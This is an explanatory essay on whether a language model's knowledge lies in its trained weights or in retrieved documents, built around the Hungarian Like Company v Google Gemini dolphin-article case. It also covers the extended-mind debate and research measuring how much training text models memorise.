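# Where a Model's Knowledge Ends and Its Training Data or Retrieval Corpus Begins

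## What are the places where an AI system's information can sit?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using a very large set of numbers. Developers determine those numbers beforehand by training the model on text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that run on such models, and they can also search the web while they answer. An answer may draw on what the model retained from training, on documents the product has just looked up, or on both, and readers can seldom tell which from the answer alone. The difference matters when someone tests whether a model could help make a weapon, when engineers claim to have removed knowledge from a finished model, or when a court has to decide who is liable for a chatbot's output.

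A lawsuit in Hungary gives a small example. On 21 July 2023 Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, published an article on one of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, about a singer called Kozsó who wanted to keep freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot (first called Bard, now Gemini) for a summary in Hungarian of the site's article on "Kozsó's plan to introduce dolphins into the lake". The summary included a pool, its measurements and critics of the plan, none of which were in the article. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, it described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, with 1,000 cubic metres of water in it, and said critics feared that the dolphins would not adapt and that the building work would harm the environment.

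Like Company sued Google, and the Budapest court sent questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. The European Copyright Society called the whole reference "factually murky", and the papers leave much about the exchange unclear. The Court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the answer only as "a detailed response" that included information from the publisher's news media. It gives 7 February 2024 as the end of the alleged infringement, while the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives 31 May 2024. Accounts also differ on who typed the question. Rijo writes of an unknown user, while the law scholar Andres Guadamuz, in TechnoLlama's *First case on AI and copyright referred to the CJEU*, writes that the publisher typed it.

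### Where the dolphin summary could have come from

Part of the answer could be written from the question alone. The user had already mentioned the website, the singer, the dolphins and the lake, and a chatbot can write a fluent paragraph about them without access to the article.

The chatbot is unlikely to have recalled the article itself from training. Paul Keller used dates to argue this in *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, published by Wolters Kluwer in May 2025. Training a large model generally takes months, and its training text commonly stops well before the product goes into use, so a model answering questions in late 2023 is unlikely to have trained on an article from July 2023. Keller concluded that the chatbot almost certainly worked from the live content of the site. His argument is good, but narrower than it looks. He used the earlier end date, and the later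 one falls ten months after the article came out, which leaves more room for a newly trained model. The dates also apply only to this article. Kozsó said he had cherished the dream for more than 20 years, so older reports of it could have been in the training text of any model Google was running.

Live retrieval fits better with Google's statement to the Budapest court that the chatbot collects data through Google Search. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the Court of Justice on the case, takes the same view. In the headings of *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and holds that the chatbot has "presumably" used them to answer users. That presumption is about the articles in general and does not explain the pool.

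The pool might have come from other pages. Guadamuz, following the researcher Balazs Bodó, found that the article was 579 words long and seemed to consist of summaries of other websites, newspaper pieces and television interviews. A search for the singer and the dolphins could well have returned some of that coverage alongside the article or instead of it.

Google told the Budapest court that most of the response was "hallucination", the usual word for fluent output with no basis in fact. Google had an interest in saying so, since an invented answer would draw less on the publisher's work. The arithmetic gives the claim some support. A pool of 25 by 15 by 5 metres holds 1,875 cubic metres when full, so either the figures came from a careless source or the chatbot made them up. A detail's absence from the publisher's article doesn't settle which, because it could have come from another page.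 Settling it would take a record of the text that Google's system gave the model before it answered.

### How training turns text into weights

Developers train a model on a body of text called the training corpus. For a large model, the corpus is an enormous quantity of web pages, books, computer code and other writing. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model is a long calculation that takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside that calculation, which are called weights or parameters. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless.

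Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Lake Balaton is the largest lake in Hungary". The training program feeds in everything up to the last word and checks what probability the model gave to "Hungary". If it was 0.2, the program records an error, or loss, of −ln 0.2, which is about 1.61. It then works out, for each weight, which way a small change would reduce the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. On a second try "Hungary" might get a probability of 0.25 and the loss would fall to 1.39. Over a whole text the quantity to reduce is

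$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for all the weights together and $x_t$ for the token at position t. The program repeats the step across the corpus, in batches of many passages at a time. Developers usually go on to train the model on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, which adjusts the same weights and adds no separate store of facts.

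In general, no training sentence is stored in its own place in the weights. Training on a text adjusts a great many weights, and training on other texts adjusts many of the same ones. The developer deploys the weights and the code that runs them, but not the training corpus, so the model cannot open the corpus to check a quotation or find the page a claim came from. Given a text c, the model assigns a possible answer y the probability $p_\theta(y \mid c)$, where θ stands for the weights. The corpus can affect this probability only through θ.

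Converting text into tokens loses practically nothing, since software can turn the tokens back into the text. The loss comes later, when training keeps the adjusted weights and leaves the tokens behind. The referral garbles this slightly. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, Gemini stores no copies of the data it collects and instead converts them into tokens. Even without the corpus, the weights can sometimes reproduce a training text word for word. At the hearing in March 2026, Judge Octavia Spineanu-Matei asked whether Google acknowledged this risk of "textual memorization", as reported in Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*. Google's lawyer Albrecht Conrad conceded that it cannot be ruled out completely in a statistical system, but said there was no evidence of it in this case. How much a model stores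 in this way has to be measured.

### The context, and how retrieval fills it

The context is all the text the model is given when it produces an answer. It includes the user's question, the earlier conversation, and usually standing instructions from the developer that the user never sees. It also includes any article the user pastes in. Google told the Budapest court that the chatbot can display a modified version of an article when the user has already supplied the original. The context doesn't change the model's weights, so nothing from one conversation carries over to the next unless the product saves the text and inserts it again.

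Search is another way of filling the context. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system fetches documents when the question arrives and puts them in front of the model before it answers. The documents come from a retrieval corpus, which may be a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals, or the live web. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release gives "grounding" as another name for the technique and explains that it lets Gemini answer questions about current events. With the dolphin question, a typical system would go through these steps:

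1. The system turns the question into a search query, perhaps the singer's name with the Hungarian words for "dolphin" and the name of the site. In many products the model itself writes the query, and also decides whether to search at all.
2. A search program looks for matches in the retrieval corpus. It may look for shared words. It may also compare meanings, by converting the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers, built so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists, and picking the closest.
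3. A ranking program puts the results in order and keeps the top few. If the right article comes twelfth and the system keeps five, that article has no effect on the answer.
4. The system inserts the surviving passages into the context beside the question, often as excerpts because whole pages take up too much room.
5. The model generates the answer token by token, with the same calculation and the same weights as it would use without the documents.

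The last step is why retrieval does not rule out invention. The passages change the probabilities, often greatly, but nothing in the procedure confines the model to what they contain. Suppose the search had returned only the headline of the dolphin article and a sentence or two. A model told to summarise would have had very little to work with, and the likeliest continuation might well have been a plausible but invented pool and critics. Keller's account and Google's would then each be right about part of the answer. This is a guess, but it fits the known facts at least as well as either account alone.

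### Parametric knowledge, contextual knowledge and closed-book tests

Researchers call information that a model can supply from its weights alone parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters. Information that it takes from the context is contextual knowledge. Like Company told the Budapest court that the chatbot's response showed it "knew" the article, a word that the Court's summary explains as "had accessed". On that reading, the article was contextual knowledge. If "knew" meant parametric knowledge, the same complaint would be about training, a different act that Google would have carried out at a different time.

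To find out what a model can supply from its weights, researchers give it a closed-book test, in which it answers questions without documents, search or other tools. The question itself remains in the context, so its wording can give the model part of the answer. Asking where Kozsó hoped to keep his dolphins would test the model's knowledge, but the question the user put to Gemini would test much less because it revealed the lake.

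Another test compares a closed-book result with an open-book one. For a question q, retrieved passages d and some answer y, it compares the probability of y without the passages, $p_\theta(y \mid q)$, to its probability with them, $p_\theta(y \mid q, d)$. If y is very unlikely from the question alone and nearly certain with the passages, the passages made the difference. If y is nearly certain both times, the weights would have been enough, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model relied on the weights or the passages when it had both.

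### The model and the product

A closed-book test examines a bare model, meaning the weights and the code that runs them. Most people only use a deployed product, in which the developer has added standing instructions, a search tool, file uploads and often input and output filters. The model and the product usually share a name. According to the referral, Gemini is neither a database nor an information retrieval system, yet a few lines later it uses the Google Search database to collect data. Both statements can be true, the first of the model and the second of the product. Google's lawyers relied on the same ambiguity at the hearing, intentionally or not. They told the judges that the model constructs new text by predicting the next word and does not retrieve stored passages, which is a fair description of a bare model but omits the search engine attached to it.

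Because of this confusion, two of the Budapest court's four questions are about training, and Szpunar advised the Court of Justice to treat both as hypothetical.

It also makes casual experiments hard to interpret. In 2025 Guadamuz put the dolphin question to five chatbots. ChatGPT replied with 215 words and Gemini with 235, while Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity gave no summary, though Perplexity offered wider information about dolphins in Lake Balaton. The products may have differed in whether they searched, which index they used or how readily they decline a request. Any of these could produce the same pattern even if the weights were identical, so the results are not necessarily a comparison of what the five models know.

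### Four questions

Separating these parts turns the question "Did the chatbot know about the dolphins?" into four questions, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

Information can sit in a particular trained model's weights before anyone asks the model anything. The weights Google was running that day may or may not have contained some trace of the article, or of older stories about Kozsó's dream. We can't tell from the summary, because the model could have had such a trace without using it.

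What someone can get out of the model depends on how they ask as well as on the weights. With search switched off, an ordinary request might produce nothing about the dolphins, while giving the model the article's opening sentence and an instruction to continue might produce more. One failed attempt therefore doesn't show that the model can't produce the information.

The question "What produced this answer?" is about the cause of one piece of text on one occasion. To answer it, we would want to know whether the summary would have been different if the search had returned nothing, or if the model had never trained on anything about Kozsó. The mentions of the pool and the dolphins may have different causes even though they appear in the same paragraph.

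The original source of the information is outside the AI system. Suppose Google's records showed that Gemini took the singer's plan directly from balatonkornyeke.hu. If Guadamuz and Bodó are right about how the site works, its article was compiled from other outlets' reports, which trace back to a television interview in which Kozsó talked about dolphins.

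## What does it mean to say that a system knows something?

When Like Company said that Google's chatbot "knew" its article, it meant that the chatbot had access to it. Philosophers usually require more than access. On most accounts, someone who knows a thing must at least believe it, and it must be true. Two disagreements about what belief requires matter for AI systems. One is whether a mind must store a fact to believe it, and the other is whether the fact can be stored outside the head.

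### Beliefs that nobody has stored

Most philosophers of mind largely accept representationalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). On this view, a person who believes there are eight planets has something in the mind that represents that fact. The same person presumably also believes there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and so on forever, but nobody stores all of those beliefs separately. Representationalists therefore distinguish explicit beliefs, which the mind stores, from tacit beliefs, which a person can quickly derive from the stored ones.

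Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who rejects representationalism, argues in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) that this repair fails. In his example, Cynthia has four bottles of Lucky Lager in her fridge door. She has about a billion closely related beliefs about the beer, which differ in brand, price, place, number and a few other details. Storing even 1% of them would take 10 million representations for the contents of one fridge. Almost all her beliefs must therefore be tacit, and where they end depends on what counts as quick derivation.

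Schwitzgebel thinks this limit is far too loose. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so anyone who knows this rule can work out in a second or two that 112 is not divisible by 3. But most people didn't believe this before doing the sum; they were only disposed to form the belief if they thought about it. He also doubts that any experiment could distinguish Cynthia's stored beliefs from her derived ones.

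The main rival view, dispositionalism, does not require a belief to be stored. On this view, to believe something is just to have certain dispositions, such as to agree with it when asked, to be surprised if it turns out false and to rely on it when making plans. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum criticise this view and argue that beliefs are relations to structured representations in the mind.

The dispute applies differently to a retrieval corpus than to a language model's weights. A corpus can contain the sentence "Lake Balaton is the largest lake in Hungary", so the fact is explicit there if it is anywhere. Training does not store such a sentence in the weights. To credit the model with knowing the fact, a representationalist would have to find a pattern in the weights that represents it, while a dispositionalist would only check whether the model answers correctly across many wordings and draws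 the right consequences.

It is also hard to say whether a model knows something it has to derive. Suppose a model can give the areas of two lakes, but no training text compared the lakes. It might name the larger one at once, or only after writing out several lines of working. The example of 112 suggests that in the second case the model didn't know the answer beforehand. But quickness comes in degrees, so there is no natural cut-off. Anyone who tests for tacit knowledge has to choose how much working to allow, and two testers who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

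Some regularities cannot even be derived from anything stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess computer whose programmers gave it many specific strategies. The computer almost always tries to bring its queen out early. A few games would reveal this habit, but no line of the program contains that aim or anything from which it quickly follows.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known argument for a store of knowledge outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

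Most people would say that Inga, who remembers the museum's address, believed it was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he looked in his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They reject the alternative view that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. They say it adds a pointless step to the explanation of everything he does, as would explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should also count when it happens elsewhere.

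They then imagine Twin Otto, whose body and brain are identical to Otto's but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, so on their view he has a different belief from Otto. Two companies could build support chatbots on the same model and connect each chatbot to its company's manuals. The models alone would give the same answers in a closed-book test, but on Clark and Chalmers's reasoning the two chatbots could believe different things about, say, how long a warranty lasts.

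They do not count every useful object as part of someone's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it has four features:

1. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

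Clark and Chalmers consider the first three criteria crucial but the fourth arguable, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. They expect the internet to fail several of the criteria unless the person using it is unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

### A causal link or a part

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the whole argument rests on a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* they ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and give what they take to be Clark's answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." A nerve has a close and reliable causal link with the muscle it drives, but it is not part of the muscle. In the same way, Otto's constant use of the notebook would not make it part of his memory.

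They argue that a thing must have the right intrinsic nature to be part of a mind. They propose that cognition involves particular kinds of causal process and "non-derived content", meaning content that doesn't depend on a social convention. They hold that the states of Otto's brain have meaning without any such convention. But the ink in his notebook stands for an address only because English speakers use those marks that way.

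In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that his view doesn't require the pencil to think. A single cell in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, yet it is part of a system that does. The close link between Otto and his notebook is meant to show only that the notebook is part of Otto's cognitive system, which it can be without being cognitive by itself. Clark also imagines Martians who can store exact images of pages they have seen and read them later at will. Most people would call this memory, although the Martians are storing ordinary conventional text.

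This answers the pencil example, but it doesn't settle how close a link has to be, which is the harder question for any retrieval system. Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) also defends the extended mind against the two critics. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, likewise deny that the argument commits the fallacy, but they add that the system as a whole must take responsibility for its meaningful activity, a demanding condition that a chatbot repeating a search result would have trouble meeting.

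Adams and Aizawa's test, which requires non-derived content, may also exclude the weights. A retrieval corpus fails it because the meaning of its text is conventional. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider several philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models have genuine internal representations. If they are wrong, the model alone has no non-derived content for the documents to supplement, and the test gives no reason to draw the boundary of knowledge at the weights.

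### Would the whole web count?

Clark and Chalmers wrote before people had the web on their phones. Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, imagines Otto replacing his notebook with a phone. The phone gives him the museum's address faster and more reliably, so it would be odd to say he has forgotten it. But it also gives him the address of almost every other major museum. Laura, another of Ludwig's characters, checks Wikipedia just as automatically. By the same reasoning, she knows the populations of thousands of cities and the birth dates of hundreds of thousands of people.

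Only the condition of past endorsement excludes these facts, and Ludwig argues that this condition is untenable. Suppose Laura also edits Wikipedia in bulk. She once updated the population of Tijuana but not that of Guadalajara, and no longer remembers which pages she changed. The condition implies that she knows the first figure but not the second, even though she would look up both in exactly the same way. The two cases differ only in what she did in the past, whereas Clark and Chalmers based their case on what a resource does for its user now.

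Other philosophers tried to draw the line by function or integration. Mark Rowlands required that a process belong to the subject roughly as digestion does, by being integrated with everything else the subject does. Ludwig replies that Laura's phone is as well integrated into her habits as Otto's notebook is into his. Accounts that stress how brains and tools complement each other face the same problem.

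Ludwig concludes that defenders of the extended mind should accept the explosion of knowledge, which he thinks is less absurd than it sounds because it covers only simple facts. On his account, Laura knows Darwin's birth date because it is in the first sentence of Darwin's Wikipedia article, but she doesn't know that he became secretary of a geological society in 1838, which is buried further down. Nor does she understand Darwin's work merely because she can look it up. The limit on buried facts has weakened since 2014, as a chatbot with search can now find them in the article for her.

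The requirement of automatic trust is a different kind of obstacle. Smart and Clowes discuss how scrutinizing online information, though an intellectual virtue, seems to stop that information from counting as the user's own belief. They describe a proposal by the philosopher Lukas Schwengerer to judge integration along several dimensions, so that extended knowledge would not require uncritical acceptance.

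### The weights, a private corpus and the live web

A retrieval-augmented model looks much like Otto, and Clark himself helped test the comparison. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) divided 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, into 7,931 paragraphs. For each question, their program found the 20 closest paragraphs and put them into the context of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They called the result Digital Andy.

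With retrieval off and a standard instruction, GPT-3.5 responded that it was not familiar with "wideware", a term from Clark's work. With retrieval on, it explained the term correctly, much as Otto can give the museum's address by consulting his notebook. But GPT-3.5 also explained the term with retrieval off when the instruction was to impersonate Clark. The weights were therefore sufficient, and the documents may have been redundant. Otto presumably has the address only in his notebook. A second problem, raised by Smart and colleagues, is that their program started every search and the model only received the results, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself. They conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system.

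Neither problem applies to retrieval in every case. If the model decides when to search, much of the second difference from Otto disappears. Redundancy varies from fact to fact. When the researchers asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the model failed under both instructions without retrieval and succeeded with the paragraphs. It failed again when they divided the same publications into longer sections, because the search returned nothing that mentioned Lolo, even though the text about the cat was still in the corpus.

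Clark and Chalmers wrote their conditions for things outside the skull, and the weights are closer to Otto's brain than to his notebook. It is still useful to hold all three stores to the same conditions:

| Condition | Weights | Fixed private corpus | Live web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant presence | Met: every answer depends on them | Met if the product searches it for every question | Often unmet: many products search only for some questions |
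| Easy access | Depends on the wording of the question | Depends on how the system divides and ranks the documents | Good for prominent facts, worse for buried ones, and pages can change |
| Automatic trust | Largely met, unless the model checks its own answer | Usually met, if the developer tells the model to rely on the documents | Doubtful, and undesirable for unreliable pages |
| Past endorsement | Not met | Met by the people who approved the documents, not by the model | Not met |

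Surprisingly, the weights would fail the condition in the last row, past endorsement, even though they are the one store that everybody regards as the model's own. Training fits them to true and false text alike, and the model never considers a statement and accepts it. A company's approved manuals would come closer to passing, but only because the company endorsed them. This is another reason, besides Laura's edits, to drop the condition.

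Without it, the weights do best, and a private corpus that the system searches every time is a close second. The web does worst, mainly because of trust. A developer can change the result for either kind of retrieval without new training, by altering the search settings or the standing instructions.

### Definitions of knowledge applied to language models

Researchers who study language models mostly settled on a simpler test. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues treated models as possible knowledge bases, or stores of facts that people can query. They turned facts from databases into sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is ___", and counted the model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that this test demands little, because the model has to succeed with only one wording. It would count as knowing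 Germany's capital even if it answered "Hamburg" to a paraphrase.

Fierro and colleagues translated five philosophical definitions into tests for a model. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each definition on a scale from 1 to 5. In this summary, 1 and 2 count as disagreeing and 4 and 5 as agreeing:

| Definition | What it requires of the model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
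|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Confidence in a true statement and everything it implies, with no contradicting belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Confidence in a true statement, plus a justification that people can inspect | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | A true belief that the model reached only by aiming at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
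| Predictive accuracy | A belief that probably leads to other true and relevant ones | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The first definition is the most exact. Write B(p) for "the model has high confidence in p, compared with the alternatives". The model then believes p in the strong sense if

$$B(p)\ \wedge\ \forall q\,[(p \Rightarrow q) \rightarrow B(q)]\ \wedge\ \neg\exists q\,[B(q) \wedge (q \Rightarrow \neg p)]$$

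A system knows p if p is true, the system believes p and everything that follows from p, and it believes nothing that rules p out.

Fierro and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, with the statement "Platypuses are mammals". The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the first definition the model did not know that they are. It did know by the predictive definition, because the rule about eggs holds for most mammals.

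The example is unfair to the model, because "Mammals don't lay eggs" contradicts the other answers only if it means that no mammal ever does. In ordinary English it usually means that mammals typically don't. A zoologist could give all four answers in conversation without being confused about platypuses. The definition is also too strict for people, since nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. It has the same problem as the 112 example, but with no limit on how long the derivation can take.

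The survey also asked whether language models know things in practice. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes. These are opinions about the models of 2024, but the gap probably comes partly from different definitions of knowledge, since the two groups disagreed most clearly over whether true belief is enough.

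### Is it only shorthand?

A sceptic can reject the question because "the model knows the capital of Germany" might be only a convenient way of talking, as when astronomers say the sun goes down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such views about human belief instrumentalism. Hard instrumentalists say that there are no beliefs, only a useful way of talking. Softer ones compare beliefs to the equator, which isn't a visible line on the ground, even though it's true that some countries lie on it and others don't.

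Smart and colleagues are similarly cautious. They think it is far from clear that words like "belief" and "knowledge" suit Digital Andy, and suggest that doubtful readers speak of an extended computational process instead. Their argument about where the system ends holds with either set of words. A sceptic may therefore be right that "knowledge" is the wrong word without having settled whether search tools or notebooks are part of the system.

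Much of the disagreement disappears once people say which of the four questions they mean. A representationalist who looks for a fact in the weights is asking what the weights store. Petroni's gap test shows what a particular wording can get out of a model. The definitions that require justification or virtue also depend on what produced the answer and where the information came from. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing them partly by tracing a belief to training documents, or by checking that the model actually used a reliable document in its context. Someone who says Gemini knew about the dolphins because it could search for them does not contradict someone who says its weights held nothing about them.

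One of the remaining disagreements is about credit. Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* starts from a prominent view that a knower must deserve credit for reaching the truth through their own cognitive abilities, which philosophers usually place inside the head. If a model copies a correct address from the first search result, some of the credit seems to belong to the search engine, and we could not determine how to divide it even with a complete record of the search.

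Philosophers also disagree about where the system ends. Two products could answer every question identically, one from its weights and the other by searching a corpus each time. A dispositionalist who counts the corpus as part of the second product must say that both know the same things. A critic like Adams or Aizawa can accept every fact about storage, access, cause and origin and still say that the second product only looks things up. Disconnecting the corpus would change the second product's answers, but Clark and Chalmers could reply that damaging the first product's weights would change its answers too.

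## How much of its training data does a model store?

A language model's weights are far smaller than its training corpus, so they cannot hold all of it. The model can still reproduce some texts word for word, a risk that Google's lawyer conceded in the dolphin case. A model has memorised a text if its weights hold information about that particular text beyond what general patterns of language would supply. Researchers measure memorisation either by trying to make the model output the text, which they call extraction, or by counting the bits of information the weights hold about it.

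### Asking for the rest of a passage

The standard test uses 100 tokens of a training text. The researcher gives the model the first 50, called the prefix, and has it continue by choosing the most likely token at each step. If the next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the researcher counts the passage as extracted. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (A. Feder Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the accepted minimum for a match, because shorter matches are often coincidences. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from almost any story.

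Products usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so one yes-or-no result is a poor guide to how often they would produce a passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced it with the probability that the model produces the whole ending from the prefix:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

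A researcher with access to the weights can run the passage through the model once and compute the probability of its 50-token ending, without generating anything. This probability is usually tiny because it is the product of 50 numbers below 1. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, the whole ending would have a probability of only 0.5%. Researchers therefore often treat 0.1% as a success, which still requires an average of about 87% per token.

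Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, gave the true ending of one passage a probability of 14.3%, so it would produce that ending about once in seven tries. The yes-or-no test misses this passage because the model's most likely continuation differs slightly from the book. Requiring exact matches also lowers the count of extractable sequences. Of the Wikipedia sequences they tested on OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, 1.42% were extractable word for word and 2.57% when small differences were allowed.

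### Counting the bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue that a correct continuation doesn't prove memorisation, because a model can print the sum of two numbers without having seen that sum in training. They therefore define memorisation by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store the text with the model's help. The ideal compressed length of a text x is −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to x.

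Their definition separates what a trained model holds about a dataset from what it holds about the process that produced the data. Write X for the dataset, Θ for that process and Θ̂ for the trained model. H is the number of bits needed to describe X for someone who already has whatever follows the bar. Memorisation is then

$$H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat{\Theta})$$

This is the saving that the trained model brings to someone who already understands the process perfectly. Nobody has the true process for English, so Morris and colleagues use a second, stronger model as a reference. For a single text the estimate becomes

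$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \max\{p_\theta(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the tested model needs 140, the tested model has memorised 60 bits of it. If the passage gives the value of 2 to the power of 100, a reference model that can do the arithmetic already predicts the digits, so the tested model's correct prediction counts as generalisation.

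Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings to find the most a model can store. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Such data has no patterns from which a model could generalise, so a model that predicts a string better than chance must have stored something about it.

Morris and colleagues trained small models from scratch on datasets of different sizes, for a million steps each. The models stored the small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the amount each model stored levelled off. One model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per weight, which is enough for about 36,000 complete strings. The average was 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little. Morris and colleagues summarise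 the capacity as about 3.6 bits per weight, and the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same figure.

The project used hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, but the capacity figure comes from models with at most 20 million weights. The project used the largest models to test a different prediction, about how well an outsider can tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data.

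The result changed when Morris and colleagues used real text, in the form of 64-token passages from the web with all duplicates removed. Memorisation rose as they added passages until the dataset outgrew the model's capacity, and then it fell. At about the same point, the models started to improve on passages that weren't in their training data. This is probably because a full model can no longer store separate details for every passage, and storing a pattern shared by thousands of passages reduces the loss more than storing the details of one.

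The fall partly depends on the reference model, which was trained on the same passages and many more. A text that both models have memorized scores zero. This probably matters little for web passages that appear once, but it would hide memorization of a famous novel.

### Two bits of fact and 3.6 bits of string

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts and got a lower figure, 2 bits per weight. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Software then wrote biographies from these facts, choosing among 50 sentence templates for each fact so that the same facts appeared in different wording. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify. The birth city, university, subject and employer bring the total to about 47 bits per person,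 not counting the name.

After 1,000 encounters with each fact, the models held about 2 bits of fact per weight. After 100 encounters they held about 1.

The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model stored about exact sequences of random tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts in a biography, not its wording, and the models could also supply those facts in answer to a question such as when someone was born. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore doesn't show that a model has 1.6 bits per weight left over for wording.

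Neither figure holds for all models. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on random facts, showing them each fact up to 40,000 times, until the models got every fact right. Counting all the weights, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight on their larger datasets. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a test like Morris and colleagues' to another family of small models and found only about 0.78 bits per weight.

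Junk in the training data also reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, and each useful fact appeared 100 times during training, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. The loss was much smaller when each fact appeared more often.

### Eight billion weights and 15 trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a recent Meta model with 8 billion weights and a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity would be

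$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.88 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A token averages about four characters of English, so the corpus would be around 60 terabytes of plain text. (Morris and colleagues' figure of 7 terabytes would mean less than half a character per token.) The weights could hold about 0.006% of that text, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Even if software compressed the corpus to a tenth of its size, it would still be over 1,600 times what the weights could hold.

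This estimate applies a result from models of up to 20 million weights to one 400 times larger. It also assumes that web pages use up a model's capacity as random strings do. In the experiment, a model trained on 4 million strings was shown each one about 500 times, whereas a large model may be trained on a web page only once or twice. The large model also needs its weights for grammar, arithmetic and its other abilities. For these reasons, such a model probably memorises less than 3.6 gigabytes. Its weights might be able to hold more than that in principle, since training need not find the most efficient way to use them.

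Although the weights are smaller than the corpus, they could still store whole books. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 13,000 uncompressed books of that length.

### Whole books in open-weight models

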